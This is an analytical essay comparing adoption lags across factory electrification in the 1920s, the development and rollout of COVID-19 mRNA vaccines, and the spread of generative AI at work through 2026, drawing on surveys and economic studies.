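Electricity supplied more than half of factory power before productivity began to surge. Then, in the 1920s, factory output rose by 64%, while hours worked fell by 5% and the stock of capital grew by only 8%.

Factories also adopted electricity slowly compared with the earlier cases. Electricity's share of factory power passed 10% in about 1903 and was still only 86% in 1939. Iowa's farmers went from 10% to 90% hybrid corn in about four years.

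Electric motors' share of factory horsepower is a poor measure of how fully factories had adopted electric drive, because it counts a motor that turns old shafts the same as one built into a machine. Nobody collected national figures on how factories distributed their power. The share also exaggerates the change in the 1920s, because a factory that moved from group to unit drive installed several times as much motor capacity to do the same work. The total horsepower of steam and other engines that drove machines directly fell by about a third during the decade, which is better evidence that factories were giving up the old system. Devine infers from engineering journals, machine design and the growth of utilities that unit drive did not become the main form of electric drive until after the First World War. If that is right, productivity surged at about the same time as unit drive, the last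 stage, became widespread.

### Why old factories kept their shafts

David and Wright attribute much of the delay to the fact that old factories still worked. Suppose an existing steam-powered factory spends $9 on wages, fuel and materials to make a product. A new electric factory can make it for $7, but construction adds $3 per product, for a total of $10. The owner of the steam factory should keep using it, because its construction cost is already spent and $9 is less than $10. A firm with no factory has to pay for construction either way. If a new steam factory would also add $3 per product, the total would be $12, so the firm should choose electricity.

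Both firms are well informed and are choosing correctly. The older firm will switch when repairs push its running cost above $10, or when better motors and cheaper power bring the full cost of a new factory below $9. American farmers who kept their horses after buying a tractor made a similar calculation.

Damron (2025), in *Gains from Factory Electrification*, studied reports that North Carolina's government collected from individual factories between 1905 and 1926. The share of cotton mills that used any electricity rose from 5% to 83% in that time. New mills adopted it first, and after 1915 nearly all of them started with it. Of the 136 mills that entered the industry after 1919, only 19 did not use electricity. Three of those 19 had bought an existing factory, and five were in towns where no other mill had electricity.

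Among established mills, those that ran on steam were more likely to switch to electricity than those that ran on water. Water power costs little once the wheel is in place, so owners of water-powered mills had less to gain. The same reasoning applies to differences between regions. In 1929, North Carolina's mills, many of them fairly new, bought 77% of their power from utilities, while the older industry in Massachusetts bought 41%.

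Access to power also mattered. In industries other than textiles, factories within 30 kilometres of a hydroelectric plant were more likely to use electricity than those more than 70 kilometres away. Damron also suggests that a shortage of capital held some firms back, though the evidence for this is weaker. Factories owned by corporations were 26 percentage points more likely to use electricity than those owned by individuals. The gap falls to 9 points within industries, and to 3 points after also allowing for the amount of capital invested. Well-funded firms adopted electricity more often, but they were also larger and could spread the cost over more output.

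### Hidden investment and the productivity J-curve

Firms that did reorganise had to pay for it before they saw any benefit. In *The Productivity J-Curve*, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018) argue that this spending distorts productivity statistics. When a firm buys a motor, accountants record an asset. When it pays staff to plan a new layout or learn new methods, they record wages but no asset, even if the result is just as valuable.

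A hypothetical factory has 100 workers, each of whom makes $10,000 worth of goods a year. For two years it moves 20 of them from production to work on a new layout.

| Year | Workers making goods | Value of goods | Measured output per worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | $1,000,000 | $10,000 |
| 2 | 80 | $800,000 | $8,000 |
| 3 | 80 | $800,000 | $8,000 |
| 4 onwards | 100 | $1,040,000 | $10,400 |

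Measured productivity falls by 20% in year 2 and rises by 30% in year 4, but both changes are misleading. In years 2 and 3 the factory also produced a new layout, which cost $400,000 in lost output. If the layout is worth what it cost, true output never fell. From year 4 the layout earns $40,000 a year, an ordinary 10% return. Because the layout appears in no accounts, this return appears in official figures as a gain in efficiency. Only a return above the normal rate would be a real improvement in productivity. Plotted over time, measured productivity dips and then climbs above its starting point, roughly in the shape of a J.

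The same error can affect a whole economy. In the model, true productivity growth minus measured growth is

m × s × (i − k)

Suppose recorded spending on a new technology is 1% of output, and each dollar of it comes with $3 of unrecorded spending. If spending on the technology grows 30% a year while the capital stock grows 10%, the statistics understate productivity growth by 0.6 percentage points a year. If years later recorded spending has risen to 3% of output but its growth has slowed to 5% a year, with the other figures unchanged, the statistics overstate productivity growth by 0.45 points a year. The error disappears when spending and capital grow at the same rate.

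Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate m from share prices, assuming investors can see the value of assets that accountants miss. After adjusting for the hidden assets that go with computers and software, they put American productivity 11.3% above the official level at the end of 2004 and 15.9% above it at the end of 2017. But investors also pay more for firms with little competition or exciting prospects, and the method counts some of that premium as hidden investment.

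Nobody has made a comparable estimate for factories in the 1920s, though Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite electrification as an earlier example of the same process. The J-curve may explain part of the slow growth before 1919, when many firms were paying for new layouts. It probably explains less of the surge in the 1920s, when output per hour rose by 72%. At a 10% return, hidden assets would have to be worth nearly two years of factory output to account for even a quarter of that rise. David argued that the gains had not yet arrived because factories had not yet reorganised, whereas in the J-curve some of the output exists but is missing from the statistics.

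### Evidence from individual factories and counties

National figures cannot show whether electricity caused the surge, since many other things changed after the war. Damron's records allow a closer test because they follow the same cotton mills before and after they adopted electricity. Mills that adopted it raised output per worker by about 10% compared with mills that did not. Total factor productivity, which also accounts for the number of spindles and horsepower, rose by about 9%, so adding machines and power explains little of the gain. The mills did not run more night shifts or make noticeably better cloth either. The reports do not describe layouts, but Damron concludes by elimination that the mills gained by rearranging production.

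Mills that used only electricity produced about 11% more per worker than mills with none, while mills that combined it with steam or water produced about 1% more, an increase that could easily be chance. This pattern fits David's account and gives it some support, but the comparison is between different mills, and the fully electric ones may have been newer or better managed.

In *Powering Up Productivity*, Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues (2020) present the main challenge to David's account. They compared industries across American counties and found that electricity raised output per worker quickly, in contrast to the established story, and that the gains lasted. Factories soon added equipment and changed how they organised work. Productivity rose without employment growth where firms were already large, while output and employment both grew where firms were small.

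The two accounts can both be partly right, because they concern different delays. David's account combines the time before a factory gets electricity with the time it takes to use it well. If Fiszbein and colleagues are right, the second delay was short, and factories mostly waited for power lines, cheap electricity and the retirement of old plants. Adoption would then have been limited more by the time needed to supply and install the technology than by the time needed to learn to use it.

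A rough calculation suggests that the second delay still mattered. Electricity's share of factory power rose by 25 percentage points in the 1920s. If the factories behind that rise each gained the 9% that Damron found, total factor productivity in manufacturing would have grown by a little over 2%. David and Wright report that it grew by 76%. According to Damron, studies of the sources of growth, including David's, attribute between a quarter and a half of the growth to electrification. Some of the gap between 2% and 76% could come from factories that already had motors and moved from group to unit drive. Damron's data cannot detect this change because they record only whether a factory used electricity. New factories may also have gained more than old ones that converted.

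### Other causes, and the case as a forecast

David and Wright reject a purely technical explanation. More than a million Europeans a year moved to the United States before 1914, until war and then new laws cut this off. Industrial wages in the 1920s were 50% to 70% higher, relative to prices, than a decade earlier, which gave employers a strong reason to save labour. Factories also copied Henry Ford's assembly methods, which he shared openly. David and Wright infer a common cause because productivity growth sped up in 13 of 14 groups of industries. But expensive labour also affected nearly every industry, so this evidence cannot separate the effect of electricity from that of wages.

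Real wages also jumped in Britain, and factories there electrified between the wars. Output per unit of capital rose in every group of manufacturing industries between 1924 and 1937, much as it had in America. Productivity growth in British manufacturing rose from 0.6% a year before 1914 to 1.9%, far below the American rate of more than 5% in the 1920s. David and Wright suggest that Britain had fewer suitable managers and workers, partly because apprenticeships were declining and too little technical schooling replaced them.

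Writers often cite factory electrification to argue that any major technology will take decades to produce benefits. In the speech *The AI Moment?*, Daly (2026), president of the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, counts nearly 100 years from the first experiments with electric current to the productivity gains. She compares banks that use AI for single steps in approving loans to factories that switched to electric motors but kept their old floor layout. The length of the delay depends on the starting date, as it does for solar panels and electric cars. About 36 years passed between the first factory motor and 1919, and much of that time was spent developing better motors, turbines and machine tools. Automating development might shorten that work, but it would not make usable factories wear out sooner.

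David and Wright warned in 1999 against using electrification to predict the path of computers. They had found that computers spread through the economy in the 1980s at almost the same rate as motors had spread through factories between 1899 and 1914, but they thought this was probably a coincidence. The later spread of computers would depend on decisions that firms and governments had yet to make. Other countries' experience supports their caution. Britain built most of its national electricity grid between 1929 and 1933, and by the end of the 1930s its factories used electric power about as widely as American ones. Japanese factories had relied on steam for a much shorter time, and from the mid-1920s electricity spread through them at about the same pace as in the United States.

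## COVID-19 vaccines: what remained when design took days

Getting vaccinated takes only an injection or two, whereas factories needed new machines, buildings and routines before electric motors paid off. Scientists at Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) settled on the design of their messenger RNA (mRNA) vaccine against COVID-19 in two days. Authorisation took another eleven months, and in August 2022 about a third of Americans were still not fully vaccinated.

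An mRNA vaccine is a set of genetic instructions inside a tiny bubble of fat. Cells follow the instructions to make a harmless copy of the virus's spike protein, which the immune system learns to recognise. Adapting the vaccine to a new virus mostly means changing the instructions.

### From the virus's sequence to the first injections

The table covers Moderna's vaccine. The early dates come from Moderna's press release *63 days from sequence selection to Phase 1 study dosing*, and most of the later ones come from the *Moderna COVID-19 Vaccine VRBPAC Briefing Document* (2020), which the US Food and Drug Administration wrote for its advisers.

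| Date | Event | Days since previous event |
|---|---|---|
| 11 January 2020 | Chinese authorities share the virus's genetic sequence | |
| 13 January | Scientists finalise the design | 2 |
| 7 February | Moderna finishes the first batch for human trials | 25 |
| 16 March | The first volunteer receives a dose | 38 |
| 7 November | Cut-off for the data that first showed the vaccine worked | 236 |
| 30 November | Moderna applies for emergency authorisation | 23 |
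| 18 December | The FDA authorises the vaccine | 18 |

Design took two of these 342 days, and more than two-thirds of them passed between the first trial dose and the first results. The vaccine from Pfizer and the German company BioNTech was slightly ahead by the end. Margaret Keenan, aged 90, received the first approved dose in Coventry, England, on 8 December 2020, and American vaccinations began six days later.

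Before COVID-19, the fastest vaccine had been the one for mumps, which took four years in the 1960s, according to Simons Foundation's *Scabs and Failure* (2021). A conventional vaccine usually spends two to four years in laboratory and animal tests before human trials. *Factors associated with acceleration of clinical development for infectious diseases* (de Jong, Hermans and colleagues, 2024) examined 81 drugs and vaccines that European regulators authorised between 2012 and 2022, and found a median of 7.3 years from first human trial to authorisation. The four fastest COVID-19 vaccines took 8 to 10 months, and three Ebola vaccines took 61 to 69 months. The median includes twelve COVID-19 products and leaves out every product that failed, so it probably understates the usual wait.

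### The decades before the two days

Scientists could finish the design so quickly because they had already solved the hard problems. Lalani, Nagar and colleagues (2023), in *US public investment in development of mRNA covid-19 vaccines*, trace the vaccines to four inventions:

- **The fat bubble.** Free mRNA breaks down quickly in the body. Pieter Cullis and colleagues at the University of British Columbia developed particles that protect it, building on a discovery of the 1960s.
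- **Modified mRNA.** Ordinary synthetic mRNA provokes violent inflammation. After more than a decade of work, Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman of the University of Pennsylvania found in 2005 how to avoid this.
- **The shape of the spike.** The spike protein changes shape when the virus enters a cell, and the immune system learns best from the earlier shape. Researchers understood this from work on another virus, for which a vaccine had failed in 1966, and they mapped the earlier shape in a human coronavirus in 2016.
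- **The vaccine method itself.** Scientists tested an mRNA vaccine in mice in 1993 and in people, against rabies, in 2013.

Lalani and colleagues count $337 million of American public spending that contributed directly to these inventions between 1985 and 2019. That is a low estimate because it leaves out $5.9 billion of indirectly related NIH grants and spending by other countries, including Canada, which paid for much of the work on the fat bubbles.

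Companies without this background could not move as fast. Okuyama (2022), in *Nurturing Deep Tech to Solve Social Problems*, compared BioNTech and Moderna with a Japanese company that did not develop an mRNA vaccine quickly, and attributed much of the difference to years of research and trials on other diseases. The case resembles hybrid corn, where breeders could adapt seed to each region only after Donald Jones had found a general method. The two days are therefore a slightly misleading measure of how fast vaccine design can be. Automated development might also shorten the decades of earlier work, but the COVID-19 vaccines are not evidence of that, because people did that work at the ordinary pace.

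### Steps that could overlap and steps that could not

Vaccine developers normally finish one stage and study the results before paying for the next. GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), a report by the US Congress's auditors, describes how six companies in the American programme overlapped the stages instead. At least half began testing on people before finishing some animal studies. Every company that reached the third and largest phase of human trials started it before the first phase had ended. Officials at one company said they might normally take six months to review second-phase data before starting the third phase, but this time took three weeks. Factories began large-scale production while the trials were still running.

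The FDA also moved faster, reviewing Pfizer's application in 21 days instead of the typical ten months, according to Science News' *How COVID-19 vaccines were made so quickly without cutting corners*. The article estimates that the developers saved 3.9 years in all: about two years on recruiting volunteers, 424 days on waiting for infections and 283 days on review. The recruitment figure is the weakest because it compares Pfizer's trial, which enrolled more than 43,000 people in under 16 weeks, with an early rabies trial that took 813 days to enrol 101. The rabies trial was small and tested an unfamiliar technology, so it may have gone slowly for many reasons.

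Researchers still had to wait for trial volunteers to fall ill. In Moderna's trial, half of about 30,000 volunteers received the vaccine and half a placebo, in two doses 28 days apart. The researchers counted cases of COVID-19 that began at least 14 days after the second dose, and planned their final analysis for when they reached 151. If the vaccine was 94% effective, about 142 of those cases would be in the placebo group, or about 1% of the roughly 14,000 people in that group whose results counted. Reaching that number takes two months where 0.5% of unprotected people fall ill each month, and 20 months where 0.05% do.

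Moderna's vaccine trial had recorded 95 COVID-19 cases by 7 November, 90 of them in the placebo group. The virus was spreading so fast that the count reached 196 two weeks later, which made the vaccine quick to test. By contrast, early work on vaccines for the related diseases SARS and MERS largely stopped after their outbreaks ended on their own, and neither disease had an approved vaccine when COVID-19 arrived.

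More volunteers would have shortened this wait, since twice as many people produce cases about twice as fast. A more effective vaccine shortens it too. Moderna's needed only 95 cases to show that it worked, but a weaker one would have needed more, much as farmers needed more harvests to be sure of a small advantage in corn yields. More volunteers could not have shortened the safety follow-up, however. The FDA wanted at least half of the volunteers to have been followed for two months after their last dose, because side effects of vaccines generally begin within six weeks. With the 28 days between doses, the final trial had to last at least about three months, however quickly infections arrived. Moderna reached the two-month mark in late November, when it already knew that the vaccine worked.

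### Who paid, and who bore the risk

A company that starts production before its trial ends may have to throw the doses away. Suppose a production line costs $200 million and the vaccine has a one-in-four chance of success. If the company waits for the trial result, it builds the line only if the vaccine works, so its expected cost is $50 million. If it builds at once, it spends $200 million whatever happens. The extra $150 million buys a one-in-four chance of selling doses some months earlier, so selling earlier would have to add at least $600 million in profit. Few vaccines could be expected to do that, but early doses were worth far more to a government facing a pandemic.

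Governments removed this limit by promising to buy doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked. From March to November 2020, the US government made awards with an estimated value of $12.8 billion for the development, manufacture or purchase of an initial 600 million doses from six companies. The terms differed, as GAO's *COVID-19 Efforts to Increase Vaccine Availability and Perspectives on Initial Implementation* (2021) sets out:

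| | Pfizer | Moderna |
|---|---|---|
| US money for development before the purchase | None | $430 million, April 2020 |
| First purchase of 100 million doses | $1.95 billion, July 2020 | $1.2 billion, August 2020 |
| Price per dose | $19.50 | $12.25, plus $3 for authorisation by the end of January 2021 |
| When the government paid | After authorisation, as doses arrived | At milestones along the way, before authorisation |

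Pfizer bore the risk that its vaccine would fail. If it had stopped development because of poor safety or trial data, the government could have ended the agreement at no cost. The contract removed the risk of having no buyer. Moderna had much less money of its own, and officials said the milestone payments helped its cash flow, so the public would have borne part of the loss if its vaccine had failed. The government paid less per dose for Moderna's vaccine but also paid for its trials, which had cost about $1.7 billion by March 2022, so the lower price does not mean the vaccine was cheaper overall.

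The other four companies, Janssen, AstraZeneca, Novavax and Sanofi, also received milestone payments. By late March 2021, only Janssen's vaccine, of these four, had American authorisation. The first production agreements with the other three were worth $4.6 billion, though the government could stop the work and pay only for what the companies had already done. The government spread the money over six companies to have enough doses even if some of them failed.

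Lalani and colleagues estimate that the United States spent $31.6 billion on the mRNA vaccines during the pandemic, up to March 2022. Of all American spending on them since 1985, about 92% bought doses, half of them for donation abroad, and about 7% paid for clinical trials. By November 2021 the European Union had signed contracts worth €71 billion for up to 4.6 billion doses, according to the European Court of Auditors' *Special report on EU COVID-19 vaccine procurement*. Most were advance purchases with upfront payments, so European taxpayers also shared the development risk.

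Some limits on supply remained despite the funding. The American programme aimed for 300 million doses, with the first available by January 2021. By the end of that month, companies had released 63.7 million. Too few factories could put vaccine into sterile vials, and trained staff were scarce. One manufacturer waited 4 to 12 weeks for materials that had taken a week before the pandemic.

### Shortage, delivery and refusal

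The adoption curve for these vaccines looks like the S-curves of earlier technologies, but its early part has a different cause. Rogers's categories assume that people choose when to adopt, whereas in early 2021 the authorities largely decided who could be vaccinated and when. US advisers recommended starting with health workers and residents of care homes, followed by people aged 75 and over and frontline workers, and then those aged 65 to 74 or with medical conditions. The first people vaccinated were therefore not necessarily keener on new medicines than others, and the number of people vaccinated mainly reflected how many doses had arrived.

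Even then, doses sometimes sat unused after delivery. *Analysing the Launch of COVID-19 Vaccine National Rollouts* reports that by mid-January 2021 the United States had received 31 million doses and given 12 million of them. States often did not know how many doses they would get or when, and local clinics could not plan for deliveries they had not been told about. Neither a shortage of vaccine nor refusal explains so large a gap. Vaccination also needed complementary changes (freezers, booking systems and staff), which the authorities made within weeks. By 27 March, health workers had given 148 million of the 181 million doses delivered, and 92 million Americans, more than a quarter of the population, had received at least one.

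From then on, the limit gradually moved from supply to willingness. The government expected to have enough doses for all 265 million adults by the end of May. Vaccination slowed anyway, and in June the White House dropped its goal of giving 70% of all adults a first dose by 4 July. It aimed instead for 70% of those aged 27 and over, so adults under 27 must have had a lower vaccination rate. They had mostly become eligible last and were at least risk from the disease, but the change of target cannot show which of these mattered more.

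In an American Psychiatric Association poll at about the same time, more than one in five Americans said they would not get vaccinated. The poll proved a fair guide to the limit on uptake. By 30 August 2022, some 20 months after the first dose, 67.4% of Americans were fully vaccinated and fewer than half had also had a booster (Murayama, Kamamoto and colleagues, 2023, *Research and Nonresearch Industry Payments for COVID-19 mRNA Vaccines*). The vaccine was plentiful by then, so supply cannot account for the remaining third. Some of them were young children, who became eligible late, and some adults had probably never refused but had not got round to it.

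The European Union began buying vaccines later than Britain and the United States, ran short in the first half of 2021, and vaccinated people more slowly at first. Yet by the end of the year, 80% of its adults were fully vaccinated, according to the European Court of Auditors. Adults are about four-fifths of the population, so this was roughly 65% of everyone, not counting vaccinated children. The EU had thus got almost as far in one year as the United States did in twenty months. The shortage delayed European adoption without lowering the share of people eventually vaccinated, while the United States, with better early supply, had more trouble with refusal. The comparison is rough, and these averages hide large differences between European countries. Vaccination still spread far faster in both the EU and the United States than hybrid corn had in Iowa.

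People who refused often gave the speed of development as a reason. Most medicines take years to develop, so it was natural to suspect that something had been left out. Science News replies that the developers cut the waiting and kept the safety tests, and the trial records largely support this. Still, the trials had followed most volunteers for only a couple of months when vaccination began, and a cautious person could reasonably have wanted more. If faster development makes some people less willing to adopt, it lowers the ceiling on adoption, which offsets part of the benefit of the time saved in the laboratory. We cannot tell from the poll how large this effect was, because people who distrust the government or drug companies for other reasons may also mention speed. Murayama and colleagues suggest that payments from vaccine makers to doctors may have added to the distrust, which is plausible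 but also hard to measure.

Manufacturers have concluded that public acceptance needs separate work. In *Opportunities and challenges to implementing mRNA-based vaccines and medicines*, Iqbal, Rosen and colleagues (2024), most of them Moderna employees, look for ways to make the public more willing to take future mRNA products. Moderna has an obvious interest in the answer, but even though it could design a vaccine in two days, it still regards public trust as an unsolved problem.

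### Countries at the back of the queue

By February 2021 Israel had given more than 78 vaccine doses per 100 people. Cambodia, Pakistan, Bolivia and four other countries had given fewer than 0.1, according to *How Did We Get Here*. Most people needed two doses, so Israel had reached at least 39% of its population. The seven countries had reached at most one person in a thousand, so few people there can have had the chance to refuse a vaccine.

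Advance purchase probably widened this gap even as it sped up development. It gave the earliest doses to the governments that had ordered them, and the EU's contracts alone covered about ten doses per resident. Patents and other intellectual property also let the developers decide who made the vaccines. Even the US government, despite its heavy spending, had not secured the right to bring in a second manufacturer just to raise output. Five of the six companies had agreed to license their technology only if they chose to stop production or went bankrupt, and Pfizer, the sixth, had not agreed to license its technology even in those cases.

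It is less clear that wider licences would have produced many more doses in 2021. American defence officials pointed out that a new manufacturer would need expertise and facilities, and that teaching it might take longer than buying from another company. Storage was another obstacle. Pfizer's vaccine kept for only five days in an ordinary refrigerator, otherwise needed a freezer at −60°C or colder, and came in batches of 1,170 doses. AstraZeneca's kept for six months in a refrigerator, which made it easier to use in places with few freezers. A vaccine's design can matter as much to a rural clinic as its price, so faster development of a sturdier vaccine might have helped.

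### How far the case generalises

Few new technologies have had as many conditions in their favour as COVID-19 vaccines. Governments bought the doses and gave them away. Nearly everyone needed the same product, and using it required no changes to homes or workplaces. Because of the emergency, regulators, companies and volunteers put other work aside. De Jong and colleagues found that products for outbreaks of new diseases reached authorisation 5.4 years sooner than others, or 4.1 years sooner excluding COVID-19. But they doubt that the effort could become routine, because it overburdened researchers and regulators.

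The data from De Jong and colleagues also include five hepatitis C drugs that went from first human trial to authorisation in 40 to 52 months without the urgency of an outbreak. The researchers credit a scientific breakthrough, a new class of drug with high cure rates and few safety problems. That is some evidence that better products get through trials faster, though trials will always take some time.

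Some of the favourable conditions did not last. By January 2023 Moderna was planning to raise the price of its vaccine by nearly 400%, and a Senate committee called in its chief executive to explain (Ramachandran, 2023, *If Left Unchecked*). American support for the underlying science has also become less secure. *National Institutes of Health Funding for RNA Vaccine Research* (Chandrabhatla, Narahari and colleagues, 2026) describes growing scrutiny of the grants and warns that it could threaten decades of progress.

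## Generative AI since 2022: quick to try, slow to change work

Generative AI, software that produces text, computer code or images on request, reached the public with almost none of the delays of COVID-19 vaccines, which governments had to buy, ship and ration before most people could have one. OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, free to anyone with a web browser, and Epoch AI reports that it had 100 million users within about two months. By the spring of 2026 most working-age Americans used generative AI, but it assisted with only about 6% of working hours. In a large survey the previous winter, about nine in ten executives reported no effect on productivity or employment at their firms.

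### Who counts as a user

The Real-Time Population Survey questions a nationally representative sample of Americans aged 18 to 64 online every quarter. *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2026) counts anyone who uses generative AI, whether for a job or outside it. Its companion series, *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*, counts employed people who answer yes to "Do you use Generative AI for your job?" The question sets no minimum, so a worker who uses a chatbot to write one email a month counts the same as a programmer who uses it all day.

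The US Census Bureau surveys 1.2 million businesses in rotating groups. Since November 2025 it has asked whether the business used AI in "any of its business functions" in the past two weeks. The consultancy Kent Applied collects the results on its page *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. Ramp, which supplies corporate payment cards, counts how many of its customers pay AI companies, and FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports the totals. For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed senior executives at nearly 6,000 firms in four countries. Henseke (2026) used face-to-face interviews with about 36,600 workers in Europe for *From Exposure to Adoption*.

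| Who is counted | What counts as use | Date | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US adults aged 18 to 64 | Use generative AI for any purpose | April–June 2026 | 61.8% | Bick and colleagues |
| Employed US adults aged 18 to 64 | Use it for their job | April–June 2026 | 45.2% | Bick and colleagues |
| Workers in 35 European countries | Used it for their job | 2024 | 12% | Henseke |
| US firms with employees | Used AI in any business function in the past two weeks | Two weeks to 1 November 2026 | 25.0% | Kent Applied |
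| US firms that use Ramp | Paid for an AI product or service | September 2026 | More than 50% | FRED Blog |
| Firms in the US, Britain, Germany and Australia | Currently use AI | November 2025–January 2026 | 69% | Yotzov and colleagues |

The European figure is already old. Henseke cites another study suggesting that about three in ten European workers may have used AI tools by 2025. Podnikatel.cz's *Zdvojnásobil se počet českých firem, které používají AI* reports that 31% of Czech firms used AI to generate text, code or speech in 2026, and that 17% paid for generative AI as an online service.

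Worldwide figures are cruder. ChatGPT had about 500 million users in April 2025, about 20 million of them paying, according to press reports that Epoch AI collected. The user count does not come from a survey, and it leaves out people who used only other companies' products.

### Why the surveys disagree

At the end of 2025, the Census Bureau found that 18% of American firms used AI. The Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, which runs the American part of the executive survey, found 78%. In *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, Allen (2026) thinks most of the difference probably comes from what each survey counts and whom it samples.

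In the 18% figure, every firm counts equally, while in the 78% figure, firms count in proportion to their number of employees. Firms with 250 or more employees make up 0.9% of American firms but employ 56% of workers. If 20% of smaller firms and 70% of these large ones used AI, only about 20% of all firms would use it, but they would employ 48% of the workforce.

Weighting firms by employment accounts for only 14 of the gap's 60 percentage points. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) analysed the Census Bureau's own survey and found that this weighting raised the adoption rate from 18% to 32%.

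Wording explains some of the rest. Until November 2025 the Census Bureau asked firms about using AI in "producing goods or services", and about 10% said yes that October. Within weeks of a change in the question, the figure was 17.3%. The share among manufacturers more than doubled, though they can hardly have changed how they work so fast. Ramp had argued in *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* that the old question confused respondents and ignored departments such as finance and customer service. Ramp had some interest in the point because its own figure was much higher, but the jump suggests it was right. The executives' answers covered a broad range of AI, including machine learning for data analysis. When Allen counts only firms that use language models, the technology behind chatbots, the 78% falls to 54%.

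Survey estimates of AI adoption also depend on who responds. About one in ten respondents to the Census survey did not know whether their firm used AI. Executives should know more, but they may feel pressure to say they are using it. Some employees also use AI without their firm having decided to adopt it. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that 18% of firms used AI in a business function, while workers in 23% of firms used it for their tasks.

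None of the samples is ideal. Only about 10% of businesses replied to the Census survey in the period Bonney and colleagues studied, although that was still 117,000 businesses. Epoch AI suspects that Ramp's customers are early adopters in general. The highest figure, 86% of small businesses, comes from 2,473 alumni of a Goldman Sachs training programme, according to The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026). Owners who sign up for such a programme are unlikely to be typical.

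Allen recommends the Census figure for the share of firms using AI and the Real-Time Population Survey for the share of workers using it. The executive survey then gives an upper limit on how many workers have access to AI at work.

### A stall that did not last

In late 2025 AI use by American firms seemed to have stopped growing. In September the investment firm Apollo had published a chart showing a decline in use by large firms. Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That’s not happening* estimated from the November data that the employment-weighted share of firms using AI had dropped by a percentage point to 11%, and called demand "surprisingly flimsy".

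The Census figure stayed between 17.2% and 18.9% until early March 2026, then climbed fairly steadily to 24.6% in the two weeks to 4 October. Use rose most among large firms, where it had looked weakest. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, averaged the figures over six surveys at a time and found that the share of firms with at least 250 employees using AI rose from about 30% in February to 40.7% in October.

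Some of the apparent fall may have been noise. In late 2025 only about 2% of responses came from firms of that size, or roughly 440 in each survey. In a sample that small, a result of 12% can easily be three percentage points too high or too low, though averaging several surveys reduces the error. Meanwhile, the share of individual workers using generative AI for their job grew from 37.4% to 40.7% in the last quarter of 2025, its fastest rise up to then.

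The most recent Census figures are harder to interpret because the survey question changed. In September 2026 President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence", and in October the Census Bureau adopted the name in its question, with a note explaining it. IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* reports that "do not know" answers then rose from 9.6% to 13.9%, while "yes" answers fell from 24.6% to 24.2%. The new name may not be the cause, but the 25.0% in the next survey could be a slight underestimate.

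### Faster than the computer and the internet

SmartBrief's *AI's productivity is finally hitting the real economy* reports that 54.6% of American adults under 65 used generative AI in August 2025, nearly three years after ChatGPT appeared. About 20% of adults used a computer three years after IBM released its 1981 personal computer, and about 30% used the internet three years after it opened to commercial traffic in 1995. These starting dates come from Bick, Blandin and Deming (2025).

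Generative AI also spread faster than the general trend towards faster adoption would predict. Epoch AI extended its trend lines for household products to 2022 and got about 8 years to reach 10% of the population and 10.5 years to reach 30%. In the United States, weekly use of ChatGPT reached 10% in a little under 2 years and 30% in about 2.5 years.

These comparisons flatter AI in several ways:

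- **Price.** Somebody had to buy a computer before anyone could use it, whereas ChatGPT was free and ran on devices that people already owned. In Rogers's terms it was highly compatible and very easy to try. A better comparison might be the mobile phone.
- **Starting date.** OpenAI released GPT-3, an earlier language model, in 2020. Counting from then adds about two years, though Epoch AI finds that adoption would still be faster than the trend.
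- **Depth.** One question to a chatbot makes somebody a user. In April 2025 only about 5% of ChatGPT's users paid for it, and most of the others used weaker models than the best available.

The comparison is good evidence that free software can reach half the adults in a rich country within three years, but much weaker evidence about how soon AI will change what they do at work.

### How much work it touches

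FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* gives the Real-Time Population Survey's figures on depth of use:

| | Second half of 2024 | April–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Employed adults who used generative AI for work in the past week | 28.2% | 39.2% |
| Working hours that it assisted | 4.1% | 6.3% |
| Working hours that it saved | 1.6% | 2.2% |

In a 40-hour week, the 6.3% of hours assisted by AI is about two and a half hours, and the 2.2% saved is 53 minutes. These are averages over all workers, including the majority who did not use it that week. If users work the same hours as everyone else, AI assisted the average user for about six and a half hours and saved a little over two. Workers estimated the savings themselves, and their estimates may be inaccurate.

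The share of working hours that involve AI is the nearest equivalent to Griliches's share of corn acreage, since both measure how much of the work has moved to the new technology. If every working hour could eventually involve AI, the growth in the table implies a logistic speed of 0.25 to 0.3 a year, compared with 1.02 for hybrid corn in Iowa. At that rate, AI would assist half of all working hours in about ten years. This is only an illustration, because nobody knows the ceiling, and sales of colour televisions showed that the early part of a curve reveals little about it. The figure also leaves out work that AI systems do unattended, which may become most of what they do.

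Other measures also suggest that use is shallow. In the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, more than two-thirds of executives used AI, but average use was 1.5 hours a week. The St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) reports that in more than 80% of occupations at least a fifth of workers use AI, but in only 40% of occupations do at least half use it. According to Bonney and colleagues, 57% of the firms that use AI do so in three or fewer functions, most often sales and marketing.

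OpenAI's usage records do not depend on people's memory. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) used them to study ChatGPT Enterprise, the version sold to organisations. Total output tokens, the pieces of text that a model produces, grew sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026. They grew nearly fourfold among organisations that had signed up by June 2025, so about half of the total growth came from existing customers using the product more.

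That is far faster than the growth in working hours assisted, but token counts can overstate growth in use because they rise when models write longer answers, even if nobody relies on them for more of their work. The study also covers only paying customers of one company, and its team consisted of OpenAI employees and paid contractors. Still, a fourfold rise in nine months makes it unlikely that firms bought the product and then ignored it.

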